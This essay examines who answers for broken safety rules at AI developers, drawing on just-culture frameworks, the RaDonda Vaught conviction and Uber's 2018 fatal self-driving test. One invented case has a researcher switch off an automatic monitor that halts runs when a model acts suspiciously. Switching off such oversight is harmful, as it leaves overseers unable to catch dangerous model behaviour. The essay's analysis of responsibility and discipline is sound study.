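# Accountability for Safety-Procedure Violations in AI Development Organisations

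## What it means to answer for a broken safety rule

Companies that develop advanced AI systems have safety procedures, which are rules that they write themselves or that the law imposes to limit the harm that building, testing or releasing those systems could do. When someone breaks one of these rules, the fault may lie with that person, with a supervisor who let it pass, with the leaders who set the goals and the timetable, or with all of them. Philosophers, lawyers and safety engineers were studying how to tell these cases apart long before language models existed, and most of the vocabulary for discussing accountability comes from them.

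The procedures come in several kinds. Large developers publish frontier safety frameworks, which list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards each one requires. A release gate in these frameworks holds a model back until staff have run the tests and put the safeguards in place. Containment rules specify which networks, accounts and outside systems a model may reach during testing. Code review requires a second engineer to approve a change before it enters a product. Incident-response procedures specify whom to tell when something goes wrong, how fast, and who may switch a system off. Information-handling rules restrict who may see or pass on model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), unreleased results and security details. One person can break an information-handling rule, but several people usually have to allow a release that bypasses the gate.

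An invented case shows how complicated it can be to decide who should answer for a broken safety rule. A company's framework requires a three-day test of whether a new model can give real help with a cyberattack. The release is due on Friday, and by Wednesday evening the team has finished everything except this test. An engineer skips it. Her manager sees the empty line in the release checklist but does not mention it, and the model is released on Friday. An executive two levels up had chosen the date months earlier, to get ahead of a competitor, and had not thought about the test since.

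Any departure from a safety procedure is a breach, regardless of intent or harm, so this case plainly involves one. Almost everything else about the case is debatable.

### Four senses of "responsible"

People who argue about responsibility for a broken safety rule often switch between different meanings of "responsibility". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) follows the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart in distinguishing four of them: causal responsibility, role-responsibility, moral responsibility and legal liability.

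A person is causally responsible for an outcome if they are a cause of it, though not necessarily the only or main one. Porter and colleagues suggest asking whether the person's conduct was a necessary element in a set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome. All three people in the invented case meet this criterion. Without the engineer's omission, the test would have been done; if the manager had spoken up, the release would (let's suppose) have stopped; and a later date would have left time for the test. Whoever built a checklist that accepts an empty line also meets the criterion. Because it covers so many people, it can't settle who is to blame, and Porter and colleagues treat causation as necessary but never sufficient for blame and liability. They think this distinction should ease safety investigators' worry about naming causes. NHS England, for instance, advises its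 investigators to avoid the word "cause" because people associate it with blame.

Role-responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that go with a position. The engineer's role includes running the test, the manager's includes checking that she has run it, and the executive's includes setting deadlines that the work can meet. A company can also assign roles badly. Porter and colleagues propose that a role should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Their example of a conflict is an engineer who must deliver on time but also has a duty to make the product safe. By that criterion, the role of the engineer who skipped the test was already flawed before she skipped it.

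Cane argues in *Role Responsibility* that the role-responsibility of public institutions rests on authority and power rather than on physical and mental capacity. The same seems true of companies. The executive has responsibilities here because he could move the date, even though he wouldn't know how to run the test.

Moral blame requires more than causing an outcome and holding a particular role. According to Porter and colleagues, an outcome is morally attributable to someone only if that person caused it, could practically have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. That person deserves blame if they also failed in a moral duty or in the care that people owe one another. The engineer knew that the test was missing. She could have run it and missed the Friday deadline, or warned someone with the authority to act. How much blame she deserves for doing neither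 depends a good deal on what would have happened to her if she had done either.

Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to an order to pay compensation. In common-law countries, a crime generally requires both a prohibited act and a state of mind such as intention, recklessness or knowledge. Negligence, a common basis for civil claims, requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and harm that the breach caused and that the duty covers. If the untested model turns out to be harmless, nobody has a negligence claim, even though all three people's conduct would have been the same had it caused a disaster. An employer may also have to pay for its employee's wrongs, whatever its own conduct (vicarious liability).

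Accountability is something different again. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines it as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A person can therefore be thoroughly to blame and accountable to nobody. She can also be fully accountable and, once the forum has heard her explanation, blameless. (Porter and colleagues use "moral accountability" to mean deserving blame, which is a separate idea.)

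For Bovens, accountability requires that consequences be possible, though the forum need not impose any. He also argues that transparency is not enough, because openness does not by itself involve scrutiny by any particular forum. A company that posts a candid account of a failed release gate is being transparent, but its accountability depends on who can question it and what they can do if they find the answers unsatisfactory.

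Inside an organisation, the forum is normally the actor's manager, so middle managers are both actor and forum, answering to those above them and judging those below. This fails immediately in the invented case, because the person who should ask the engineer why she skipped the test already knows and let her skip it.

### Errors, violations and recklessness

How much blame a breach deserves also depends on its type. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) divides human failure into errors, which are unintended, and violations, which are deliberate departures from a rule. In *Managing human reliability*, Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum splits violations into routine, situational, exceptional and reckless. Situational and exceptional violations both arise from the circumstances of the work, so merging them leaves four kinds of breach, counting errors as one.

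| Kind of breach | What marks it out | Example at an AI developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Slip | The person means to follow the rule and does something else | An engineer picks the wrong file and runs the required test on last month's model |
| Mistake | The person does the wrong thing, believing it to be right | A new hire thinks that a small update needs no fresh test |
| Routine violation | The team breaks the rule as a matter of course | Reviewers approve each other's code changes unread |
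| Violation forced by circumstances | The job cannot get done within the rule | An engineer skips a three-day test with two days left |
| Reckless act | The person knows the danger and goes ahead | A researcher lifts the network limits on a test environment to save an hour, knowing what the model could reach |

According to HSE, better design can make slips rarer but training cannot eliminate them, whereas good training is the main cure for mistakes. Violations are seldom malicious. Most come from wanting to get the job done efficiently, and peer pressure, unworkable rules and incomplete understanding all contribute. HSE also warns that people often take a mistake caused by poor training for a deliberate violation, which is directly relevant to decisions about dismissal. Sabotage falls outside these categories because a saboteur intends the damage. NOPSEMA's *Human factors*, guidance from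 Australia's offshore energy regulator, leaves it to disciplinary measures.

Real breaches are harder to classify than the table suggests. The engineer's violation counts as forced only if "the job" means shipping on Friday. If the job is to ship a tested model, she could have done that the following week. The right label therefore depends on how firm the executive's date was, and on how firm she had reason to think it was. If the team had skipped the same test at its last four releases, this would be a routine violation, and perhaps one that nobody noticed any more (safety researchers call that drift the normalisation of deviance). If she knew that an earlier version had done alarmingly well on the test, skipping it would look reckless. The label matters a good deal in an organisation with a "just culture", a policy of tolerating honest error and punishing recklessness so that people report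 what went wrong.

### Many hands

Suppose the model helps someone with a cyberattack in a way that the skipped test would have revealed. The engineer left out one test among many, the manager only kept quiet, and the executive picked a date, which is part of an executive's job. They all contributed to the harm, but none of them seems responsible enough to blame. This is the problem of many hands, which the political theorist Thompson (1980) described in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible.

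Responsibility is easily diluted in AI development. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) draws on Helen Nissenbaum's analysis of software, in which no single actor is responsible for all the development decisions and separate groups of engineers build separate parts, often on top of other people's code. *Principles to Practices for Responsible AI* (2020) adds that engineers may think their responsibility stops at the quality and safety of a particular product, while managers may think theirs is to bring in revenue, which leaves some matters that neither group sees as its responsibility. *No One to Blame* (2026) sorts the obstacles to AI accountability into nine categories, and distinguishes the dilution of responsibility across roles, teams and levels from the deflection of blame on to colleagues, users or the AI system itself. That distinction seems right, because dilution can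 happen even when everyone is acting in good faith.

Bovens describes four strategies for a forum in this position. It can hold the organisation to account without working out who did what. It can start at the top and hold the chief answerable for everybody. It can treat every member as answerable for the whole, which he thinks suits only special cases such as small cabinets. Or it can judge each person on his or her actual contribution. Bovens considers this last strategy by far the most morally adequate, though it presumably also takes the most work.

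Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, thinks this last strategy goes further than people usually assume, provided that the forum rejects some familiar excuses. An engineer might say that if she hadn't skipped the test, someone else would have. But if that excuse works for her, it works for every possible replacement, and then nobody is responsible. A manager might say he had no choice. Officials who say this usually mean that they did not choose the range of options they faced, but they are still responsible for what they did within it. An executive might plead ignorance. Thompson holds executives responsible if they should have known that mistakes of this kind were probable. He gives the example of a strong incentive to finish fast, which raises the risk that safety will suffer.

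He also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. In the invented case, nobody seems responsible for "the damage from the cyberattack", but at least two people can be named as responsible for "releasing the model without the required test".

The executive's part has a counterpart in accident research. PSNet's *Human error* (2015) summarises a 2000 article in which the psychologist James Reason contrasted a person approach, which blames individuals, with a system approach, which concentrates on the conditions under which they work. The system approach separates active failures from latent conditions. *It is time to talk about people* explains that active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system or, in a hospital, with the patient. Latent conditions are weaknesses already present in the organisation that contribute to active failures under certain stresses. They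 tend to start with designers, procedure writers and senior managers, whose decisions may have been sensible at the time. Skipping the test was an active failure, while the deadline and the checklist that accepted a blank were latent conditions. The manager's silence is harder to classify. It happened on the day, like the engineer's omission, but if it was a habit, it was also part of the conditions in which she worked.

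Reason pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, with an accident occurring when the holes line up. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* points out that this image draws attention to the system more than the individual, and to randomness more than deliberate action. The image therefore suits slips better than violations. In the invented case, the holes lined up because the engineer skipped the test to meet the deadline, not by chance. A latent condition can also be someone's decision. Calling the deadline "latent" describes its place in the chain of events but leaves open whether the executive should have known better.

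### Why the shares need not add up

How responsible an engineer is for breaking a safety rule depends on what she did, what she knew and what else she could have done. Finding that others are also responsible does not reduce her responsibility, as it would if blame were a fixed quantity split, say, 60 per cent to the executive, 30 to the manager and 10 to the engineer. If her manager saw the checklist and tolerated the breach, the manager is responsible for tolerating it. The engineer is still exactly as responsible as she would have been if the manager had been on leave and never seen the checklist, because she would have done the same thing with the same knowledge.

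The deadline is a harder case because it does seem to reduce her responsibility, by narrowing her options. A flood in the server room that cost the team the same working days would have narrowed them just as much, and nobody would be to blame for it. So her responsibility shrinks because of the pressure on her, and the executive's guilt is a separate question that depends on what the executive knew and could have changed. The manager's silence might also reduce her responsibility if she reasonably took it for permission, since that would change what she believed about the rule.

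If the release had needed both her omission and the manager's signature, each of them would arguably have contributed less than someone who could release the model alone. Philosophers disagree about whether causal contributions come in degrees. Even if they do, a faulty automatic check in the manager's place would reduce her contribution by the same amount.

Thompson argues that after a major organisational disaster, the harm may exceed the sum of the individuals' faults, even once a forum has blamed everyone it fairly can. He therefore looks at responsibility for the design of the organisation, asking who had the knowledge and the power to fix the flawed process but did not.

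Unlike blame, compensation is a fixed sum, so the more one defendant pays, the less the others owe. A court that assigns percentages is dividing that sum, and the percentages do not necessarily measure blame. Neither dismissing the engineer nor finding against the executive settles whether the other is also to blame.

Actual incidents come with fewer agreed facts than this one, and they raise three questions:

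1. How much responsibility belongs to the person who broke the rule, to the supervisors who knew, and to the leaders who set the conditions?
2. Did lax management or a poor safety culture produce the breach, or would this person have broken the rule anyway?
3. Who can make each of them explain what they did, and what can that forum do to them afterwards?

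## Just culture: a procedure for deciding who is to blame

Some airlines, railways and hospitals have a written procedure for deciding whether to punish someone who broke a safety rule. Many of these procedures descend from a decision tree by the psychologist James Reason. In *Engineering a Safety Culture*, Reason (1997) argued that it is unacceptable to punish every unsafe act, but equally unacceptable to punish none, because the workforce would see a blanket amnesty as unjust. A just culture therefore needs a line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour, and the tree is his method for finding it.

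### Reason's decision tree

An investigator takes one unsafe act at a time, because an accident usually involves several, and works through these questions:

1. Did the person intend the act, and did she intend the consequences? If she intended both, this is sabotage or something like it, and probably a matter for the courts. If not, it was a slip, a mistake or a violation, and the investigator goes on.
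2. Was she under the influence of alcohol or an unauthorised drug? If so, she is highly culpable, though less so if she took the drug for a medical condition.
3. Did she knowingly break a safe operating procedure? If she did, the investigator asks whether the procedure was available, workable, intelligible and correct. Breaking a good procedure is a "possible reckless violation". Breaking a bad one is a "system-induced violation".
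4. If she did not knowingly break a rule, would a comparable colleague have done the same? If a colleague probably would have, she is blameless. If not, the investigator looks for gaps in her training, selection or experience. With such gaps, the act is a largely blameless "system-induced error", and without them it is a "possible negligent error".
5. Does she have a history of unsafe acts? A history does not necessarily make this act more culpable, but it suggests that she needs retraining or a different job.

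The comparison with a colleague is the substitution test, which Reason took from Neil Johnston. The investigator imagines someone with similar qualifications and experience in the same position, seeing events only as they unfolded. Reason also suggests asking the person's actual peers whether they could be sure they wouldn't have done the same thing.

A person can fail the substitution test and still not be to blame. Reason's example is the technician whose wiring error contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster. A properly trained technician would not have worked as he did. But he was largely self-taught, had picked up bad habits without adequate supervision, and by the inquiry's account was hardworking and keen to do a good job. Under the decision tree, his act therefore counts as a system-induced error.

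Reason estimates, from experience rather than a count, that perhaps 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts are blameless. Possible reckless violations and possible negligent errors fall in a grey area where he asks only for careful judgement, so the decision tree narrows the question of blame but does not settle it in many of the cases people would dispute.

### Marx's three categories

David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who brought just culture from aviation into American hospitals, sorts behaviour by what the person thought about the risk. His *Just Culture* defines human error as inadvertently doing something other than what one should have. At-risk behaviour is a choice that increases risk when the person doesn't recognise the risk or mistakenly believes it is justified. Reckless behaviour is conscious disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. Managers should console people after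 human error, coach them after at-risk behaviour, and punish them for reckless behaviour.

The procedure no longer treats knowingly breaking a rule as a separate category. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *ISMP on Just Culture* (2021), Marx's 2001 guide for health care executives listed four kinds of conduct: human error, negligence, recklessness and knowing violations. In PSNet's *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD* (2007), he argued that no set of rules fits every circumstance and that breaking a policy is sometimes the right thing to do.

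Suppose a researcher at an AI company is running an experiment under an automatic monitor, which halts the run whenever the model does something suspicious. It has halted her run four times in two days. She knows her company's rules forbid disabling the monitor, but she turns it off and lets the experiment finish overnight. She turns the monitor back on in the morning, and nothing bad has happened.

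Whether the rule was workable depends on what else she could have done. She had a decent alternative if the monitoring team reviews complaints within a day, but arguably not if complaints sit for a month and every experiment of this type sets off the monitor. Whether she recognised the risk is a separate question. She may have thought all four halts were false alarms, or she may have seen that one was real.

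| The researcher's situation | Reason | Marx |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workable rule, and she believes the alarms are false | Possible reckless violation | At-risk behaviour: coach |
| Workable rule, and she knows that one alarm was real | Possible reckless violation | Reckless behaviour: punish |
| Unworkable rule, and she believes the alarms are false | System-induced violation | At-risk behaviour: coach |
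| Unworkable rule, and she knows that one alarm was real | System-induced violation | Reckless behaviour: punish |

Reason and Marx disagree less in the top row than they appear to. For Reason, breaking a good rule only raises the question of whether the researcher was reckless in the legal sense, which means taking a deliberate and unjustifiable risk. An investigator who believed her might well decide that she was not. The real disagreement is in the bottom row. In Reason's tree, a bad rule moves the fault towards the system, whatever she knew. On Marx's approach, a bad rule does not excuse taking a risk that she recognised, especially when she could have stopped the experiment. Marx seems right here, because the delay that frustrated her has no bearing on how dangerous the model was.

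They also differ on whether anything needs to have gone wrong. Reason designed the tree for acts that contributed to an accident or a serious near miss, so strictly it doesn't cover her uneventful night. Marx told PSNet that the response to recklessness should be the same with or without harm, because people are accountable for the risks they choose to take. The difference matters for AI developers because most of their breaches may cause no visible harm.

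### Why harsher discipline can reduce reporting

Nobody noticed that the monitor was off, so the company will learn of it only if the researcher owns up or someone later finds out. Let D be the penalty she expects if she discloses the breach, S the penalty if the company catches her concealing it, and q the chance that it does. If penalties are all she cares about, she discloses only if

D < q × S

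In this invented example, she rates losing her job at 100, and the company dismisses anyone it catches concealing a breach, so S is 100. She thinks the chance of discovery is 20 per cent, so the expected penalty for concealment is 20. If disclosure brings a formal warning, which she rates at 10, she discloses. If the company instead takes people who admit disabling monitors off their projects, which she rates at 40, she keeps quiet. To make her disclose again, the company would have to raise the chance of discovery from 20 to more than 40 per cent. It can't increase S, because dismissal is already its harshest penalty. If it also dismissed people who disclose, D would equal S, and no chance of discovery would be high enough to give her a reason to disclose.

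Reporting falls when the added severity of harsher penalties applies to people who come forward. Severity alone does not reduce reporting, because doubling the penalties for both disclosed and concealed violations would leave the comparison between them unchanged. But once the penalty for concealment has reached its maximum, it is hard to keep added severity from applying to people who report.

Across a workforce, the effect can look like progress. Suppose a hundred employees have each broken a rule. Ten put the chance of discovery at 5 per cent, ten at 15 per cent, and so on up to 95 per cent. With S at 100, ninety disclose when D is 10, sixty when D is 40, and twenty when D is 80. Raising D from 10 to 80 would therefore cut recorded breaches by more than three-quarters without changing the actual number.

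The same inequality is also a reason not to offer a full amnesty. Before she touches the monitor, the researcher can expect a penalty equal to the smaller of D and q × S. If D is zero, she can break the rule, confess, and go unpunished. If D is 19, she still prefers to confess, and the rule deters her almost as much as it would if the company offered no leniency. For deliberate violations, the penalty for confessing should therefore be slightly below the expected penalty for hiding. Penalties do much less to prevent slips, so forgiving slips completely sacrifices little deterrence.

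A real company doesn't know q, and it controls only part of D, which also includes embarrassment and a stalled promotion. Some people also own up because they think they should, whatever the consequences.

### Evidence from aviation and hospitals

American aviation has a reporting scheme that follows this logic fairly closely. Pilots report to NASA, which has no power to discipline them. Under the terms that Reason reproduces, the Federal Aviation Administration waives fines and licence suspensions for a pilot who reports a violation within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the pilot must have had no other violation in the previous five years. The scheme received about 400 reports a month when it began in 1976 and more than 2,000 a month by the mid-1990s.

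British Airways promised its crews that it would not normally discipline anyone over a reported incident. It made an exception for conduct that no reasonably prudent employee with the same training and experience would have engaged in, a standard close to the substitution test. Reason says that the number of reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995. Reports in the two highest risk categories fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. Neither the British Airways crews nor the American pilots had a comparison group, so other changes over those years may explain some of the growth in reporting.

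Sudden falls in reporting are more informative. In 1997, freedom-of-information law forced Denmark's aviation authority to reveal the contents of incident reports. Denmark's Civil Aviation Administration (2007) says it received half as many reports in 1998 as in 1996. In 2001, parliament made reporting mandatory, confidential and non-punitive. *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* explains that parliament also made it an offence to breach that confidentiality. In the Netherlands, prosecutors charged three air traffic controllers in 2000 over a 1998 runway incursion at Schiphol. Dekker's *Just culture* (2008) cites a 50 per cent drop in incident reports afterwards. In both countries, D rose abruptly for everyone who might report, though in Denmark the change was in publicity, not punishment.

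None of this shows how many incidents went unreported. Paul Wilson of Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, told FlightGlobal he believed controllers kept quiet about more than ten incidents for each one they reported, but that was a guess. More reports don't guarantee fewer accidents either. Reason describes a Swedish study of workplace accidents in which a new reporting scheme brought more safety suggestions from staff but no significant fall in the accident rate. After a follow-up in which staff learned to recognise critical incidents, injuries were 56 per cent less severe, but accidents were just as frequent.

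All these schemes depend on someone sorting blameless acts from culpable ones, and a recent study of health care suggests that people do this rather inconsistently. Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, showed short animated videos of safety incidents to 449 people in Spain. About 70 per cent were health care staff and managers, and the rest were journalists, patient representatives and other public figures. Each participant labelled the behaviour in two videos as honest error, at-risk or reckless. Their labels matched the researchers' classification 48.4 per cent of the time, against about 33 per cent for random guessing. Agreement was 67.4 per cent for reckless behaviour and 46 per cent for at-risk behaviour. Public representatives chose "reckless" in 29.8 per cent of their judgements, and managers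 in 23 per cent.

Lorenzo and colleagues deliberately picked cases near the boundaries between categories and recruited participants through their networks, so agreement in everyday cases could well be higher. But they found the least agreement on the at-risk category, where the choice between coaching and punishment is closest, and an employee deciding whether to report herself has to guess which label she will get.

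### The conviction of RaDonda Vaught

On 26 December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, was supposed to give a 75-year-old patient, Charlene Murphey, a sedative called Versed before a scan. She typed "VE" into an automated medicine cabinet, but nothing came up because the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. She then used an override that unlocked many more medicines, typed "VE" again and took the first result, vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. She read the back of the vial for mixing instructions but did not check the name on the front. Murphey's heart stopped, and she died the next day. Vaught had told colleagues what she had done.

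Vanderbilt dismissed her in January 2018. The state nursing board first decided to take no action, but revoked her licence in 2021. In March 2022 a jury acquitted her of reckless homicide but convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult. The judge sentenced her to three years' probation.

Reason's instruction to judge each act separately helps here. Prosecutors presented the override as evidence of recklessness. But defence experts testified that nurses at many hospitals used overrides daily, and Vaught testified that Vanderbilt had told its nurses to use them because a computer upgrade was causing delays. If that is right, the override broke no rule in force, or at worst was a system-induced violation. Taking the wrong drug was a mistake that the cabinet made easy. Her failure to read the label is much harder to excuse. It passes the substitution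 test only if comparable nurses could imagine doing the same on a busy day. If they couldn't, and her training was adequate, the tree ends at "possible negligent error", which is close to what the jury found.

Under Marx's categories, the right response to Vaught seems to be coaching. He told PSNet that nurses who skip an identity check because they are sure they know who the patient is are engaging in at-risk behaviour. Vaught's skipping the label looks similar, unless she consciously recognised the danger. Marx also thinks the response should not depend on the outcome. Vaught probably would not have been prosecuted if the vial had held something harmless, even though her choices would have been the same.

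The penalties also created the wrong incentive for reporting. Vaught disclosed her error and got a criminal record. Vanderbilt did not report it to state or federal regulators, as the law required, and told the county medical examiner that Murphey had died of natural causes. An agent of the Tennessee Bureau of Investigation testified that the hospital bore a heavy burden of responsibility, but prosecutors charged only Vaught. The American Nurses Association and other bodies warned that the verdict would frighten staff out of reporting errors. The Dutch and Danish figures make that prediction reasonable.

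### Who draws the line

Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has worked as an airline pilot, thinks that procedures like Reason's start from the wrong question. He argues that people assign culpability to an act afterwards rather than discover it by investigating, and that who gets to assign it matters more than where they draw the line. Each question in the tree requires another judgement, such as what the researcher intended or by whose standards a rule was workable. Dekker argues that even calling an act a "violation" assumes that the rule was right and the worker wrong.

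Dekker's example of the problem is a 2003 European directive that protects people who report incidents from legal proceedings, except in cases of gross negligence. The state decides what counts as gross negligence, so it controls when its own promise of protection applies. Dekker considers several alternatives to leaving this decision to prosecutors and finds a weakness in each. A prosecutor based inside the aviation regulator would understand the work, but might blame a pilot to cover up the regulator's own failings. A professional board might sacrifice one member to protect the profession's reputation. Within a company, he recommends that incidents be handled by a safety department separate from line management, and that peers be involved in decisions about the person concerned.

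Dekker's objection shows that a decision tree can't replace a fair judge, but it leaves open whether some judgements are better than others. In the Spanish study, two-thirds of the labels for reckless behaviour matched the researchers', even though the cases were chosen to be difficult. That would be surprising if recklessness were only whatever the people in power decided it was.

Instead of punishment, Dekker (2024) proposes restorative practice, which begins with who is hurt and what they need. A response is restorative if it engages people in working out the right thing to do, helps them cope with guilt and humiliation, gets the practitioner back to work, and deals with the systemic causes. In *A new Just Culture algorithm*, Dekker calls this forward-looking accountability, in which people answer for making the changes and checking that they work. The researcher who disabled the monitor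 might have to explain to the monitoring team what she did, hear how it affected them, and help them reduce the false alarms. This would probably help the next experiment more than a warning letter.

But in this version everyone in the room works for the company. If the model had damaged outsiders' computers during the night, those outsiders might reasonably want more than a better monitor. Murphey's family reached a settlement with Vanderbilt that barred them from disclosing details of her death. Dekker acknowledges part of this difficulty, which is that protecting people who report can also keep information from patients and families who have a right to it.

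There are several arguments that victims and the public are also owed sanctions, starting with deterrence. After the 1996 ValuJet crash, which killed 110 people, the editor of *Aviation Week* wrote that workers needed some fear of prosecution for not doing their jobs correctly. Dekker replies that such threats deter people from reporting errors, not from making them. That is persuasive for slips, but much less so for someone who calmly weighs a risk to other people. Reason also argues that colleagues usually know who habitually bends the rules, that seeing them get away with it ruins the system's credibility, and that dismissing a reckless person protects their coworkers. A family might also think that someone who knowingly risked a relative's life deserves a penalty even if it deters nobody.

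These claims conflict less with the case for encouraging reports than the two sides tend to suggest. The disclosure inequality justifies leniency for people who come forward, but not for people who conceal a breach, and a severe penalty for concealment makes disclosure more attractive. The difficult case is someone who was reckless and then confessed. If the company punishes her, fewer people like her will confess, but if it doesn't, it will have to justify its decision to the people she endangered.

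### Applying the procedure to executives

In practice, organisations apply this procedure mostly to nurses, pilots and technicians. Marx told PSNet that when his firm described the same hand-washing lapse to hospital staff, their ideas of accountability differed radically depending on whether a doctor or a nurse had committed it. The design of the tree adds to this bias. It starts from an unsafe act, and line staff usually commit the acts closest to an accident. The outcome also depends on whether someone knowingly broke a procedure, and an executive who finds a procedure inconvenient can often change it instead. When the tree does reach management's part in events, the result is a label such as "system-induced", which doesn't identify anyone responsible.

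Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, has a flowchart that includes a substitution test and leads to recommended actions for the individual's manager as well as the individual (*A Guide to using the Fair Culture Flowchart*, 2013). The same approach could extend to more senior people, with every finding of "system-induced" starting a second assessment of whoever had the authority to fix the problem.

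Suppose the researcher's complaints about false alarms had reached the head of research, who had refused to pay for a repair. He intended that decision but no harm. He may have broken no written rule, so it is more useful to ask whether he knew that staff couldn't get their work done with the monitor on, and what he thought they would do about it. If he never considered how they would respond, Marx's approach would be to coach him. If he knew that people were switching monitors off and accepted it, his decision looks reckless.

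The substitution test needs more care at this level, because another head of research facing the same competitors might well have refused the money too. Thompson's reply to the excuse that someone else would have done the same also applies here, so the comparison should be with a prudent executive, not a typical one. Dekker points out that managers may also have been given conflicting goals, so the head of research might say that the chief executive had frozen his budget. That may reduce his blame, and it is a reason to repeat the procedure one level higher.

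A safety department can run the procedure for the researcher, and perhaps for her manager, but it is badly placed to judge the executive who sets its budget. The board or someone outside the company would have to judge at that level.

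## Uber's fatal test drive in 2018: the operator, her managers and the company

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat. Uber employed her to watch the road and take over if the software failed, but she was looking down. Federal investigators later examined both her conduct and Uber's, but prosecutors charged only her.

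The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

### The last six seconds

Uber required operators to monitor the road and the software, keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and log unusual events on a tablet. Its rules also banned phones, and operators who used one at the wheel were supposed to be dismissed. Vasquez had completed at least three weeks of training. She had driven this route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no reprimands, and had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017.

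In the garage that evening, the operator took a phone from her backpack and put it at the bottom of the centre console. Her streaming account played a television show from 9:16 until 9:59 p.m., and the crash happened at 9:58. A camera facing her showed that she looked down towards the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the stretch of road where the car hit Herzberg on its next lap.

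Vasquez told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and that she had been using the tablet, but the tablet's data showed that she hadn't touched it. Fox News reported that her lawyers later claimed that, while *The Voice* was playing, she was looking at a messaging app used by Uber's staff. The footage can't rule this out because the camera recorded where she looked but not the phone, though on either account she wasn't watching the road.

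The software had detected Herzberg in time, but it kept reclassifying her. Each change erased the tracking history that the software needed to predict where she was going. Its designers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | The software | Vasquez |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | No detection yet | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
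| 5.2 to 2.7 | The laser sensor's classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classification changes to a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classification changes to an unknown object partly in the lane, and the car plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Classification changes to a bicycle in the car's path; emergency braking is needed, but a one-second delay begins | Looks up at about 1 second |
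| 0.2 | The delay ends, an alert sounds, and the car plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Control passes to Vasquez | Starts to steer |

Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but she got no alert when it began. If the car could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limit after the delay, the software would not brake hard just to soften the impact.

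The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which Uber's system switched off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo said the two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and that the brakes could not prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its own system active. The simulated car missed Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result, and the simulation assumed perfect sensors. But Thatcham Research, a British testing body, repeated the scenario with a dummy on a closed course, and a standard Volvo either stopped in time or slowed significantly.

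An attentive operator could probably have prevented the crash too. The NTSB estimated that she would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start reacting.

### Decisions above the operator

Until autumn 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. Uber then combined the jobs, saying that this let it run more cars and that a new tablet had made logging easier. The NTSB agreed about the tablet but found that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed someone who could spot a hazard or remind her of her duties. A second person would also have discouraged her from watching television. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' subsidiary Cruise, used two people.

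Managers could still check on a lone operator by watching footage from the camera facing her. They seldom did, and usually only after someone had reported a possible infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, these checks caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained nine, although its policy was to dismiss them all. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's footage before the crash. She looked down for a third of her last trip, so a few minutes of randomly chosen video from a similar trip would probably have shown her doing so.

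By February 2018, the 18 cases had given Uber good reason to think that phone use was a recurring problem and that its checks were finding only some of it. Uber nevertheless kept one person in each car and did not make the checks routine.

The Uber division running the tests had more than 1,000 staff, but none of them worked full-time on safety. It had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations also had the duties of a safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The person responsible for getting the testing done therefore also had to decide when it was too dangerous, which is the kind of conflict Porter and colleagues warn about.

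On 13 March, five days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in testing operations, emailed a warning to seven executives and lawyers, including the head of the division and its vice-president of software. Highways Magazine's *Uber exec "warned of safety dangers before fatal crash"* (2018) reports that he wrote that backup drivers were poorly trained and kept their jobs "even if they repeatedly screwed up". SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) quotes his claim that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February". He proposed putting a second person back in each car, according to Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018).

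Miller's damage figure is hard to reconcile with Uber's records, which list 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode over about 18 months. In 33 of those, another vehicle hit the Uber. Miller may also have been counting damage during manual driving. His complaint about discipline fits the records much better, since half the operators caught using phones kept their jobs.

Uber could have stopped testing almost immediately after the email, as it did everywhere the day after the crash, even if five days was too short to rehire a second operator for every car. The email shows that someone inside the company saw the danger and proposed the right safeguard before anyone died, but not what the executives had understood the previous autumn, when they removed the second operator.

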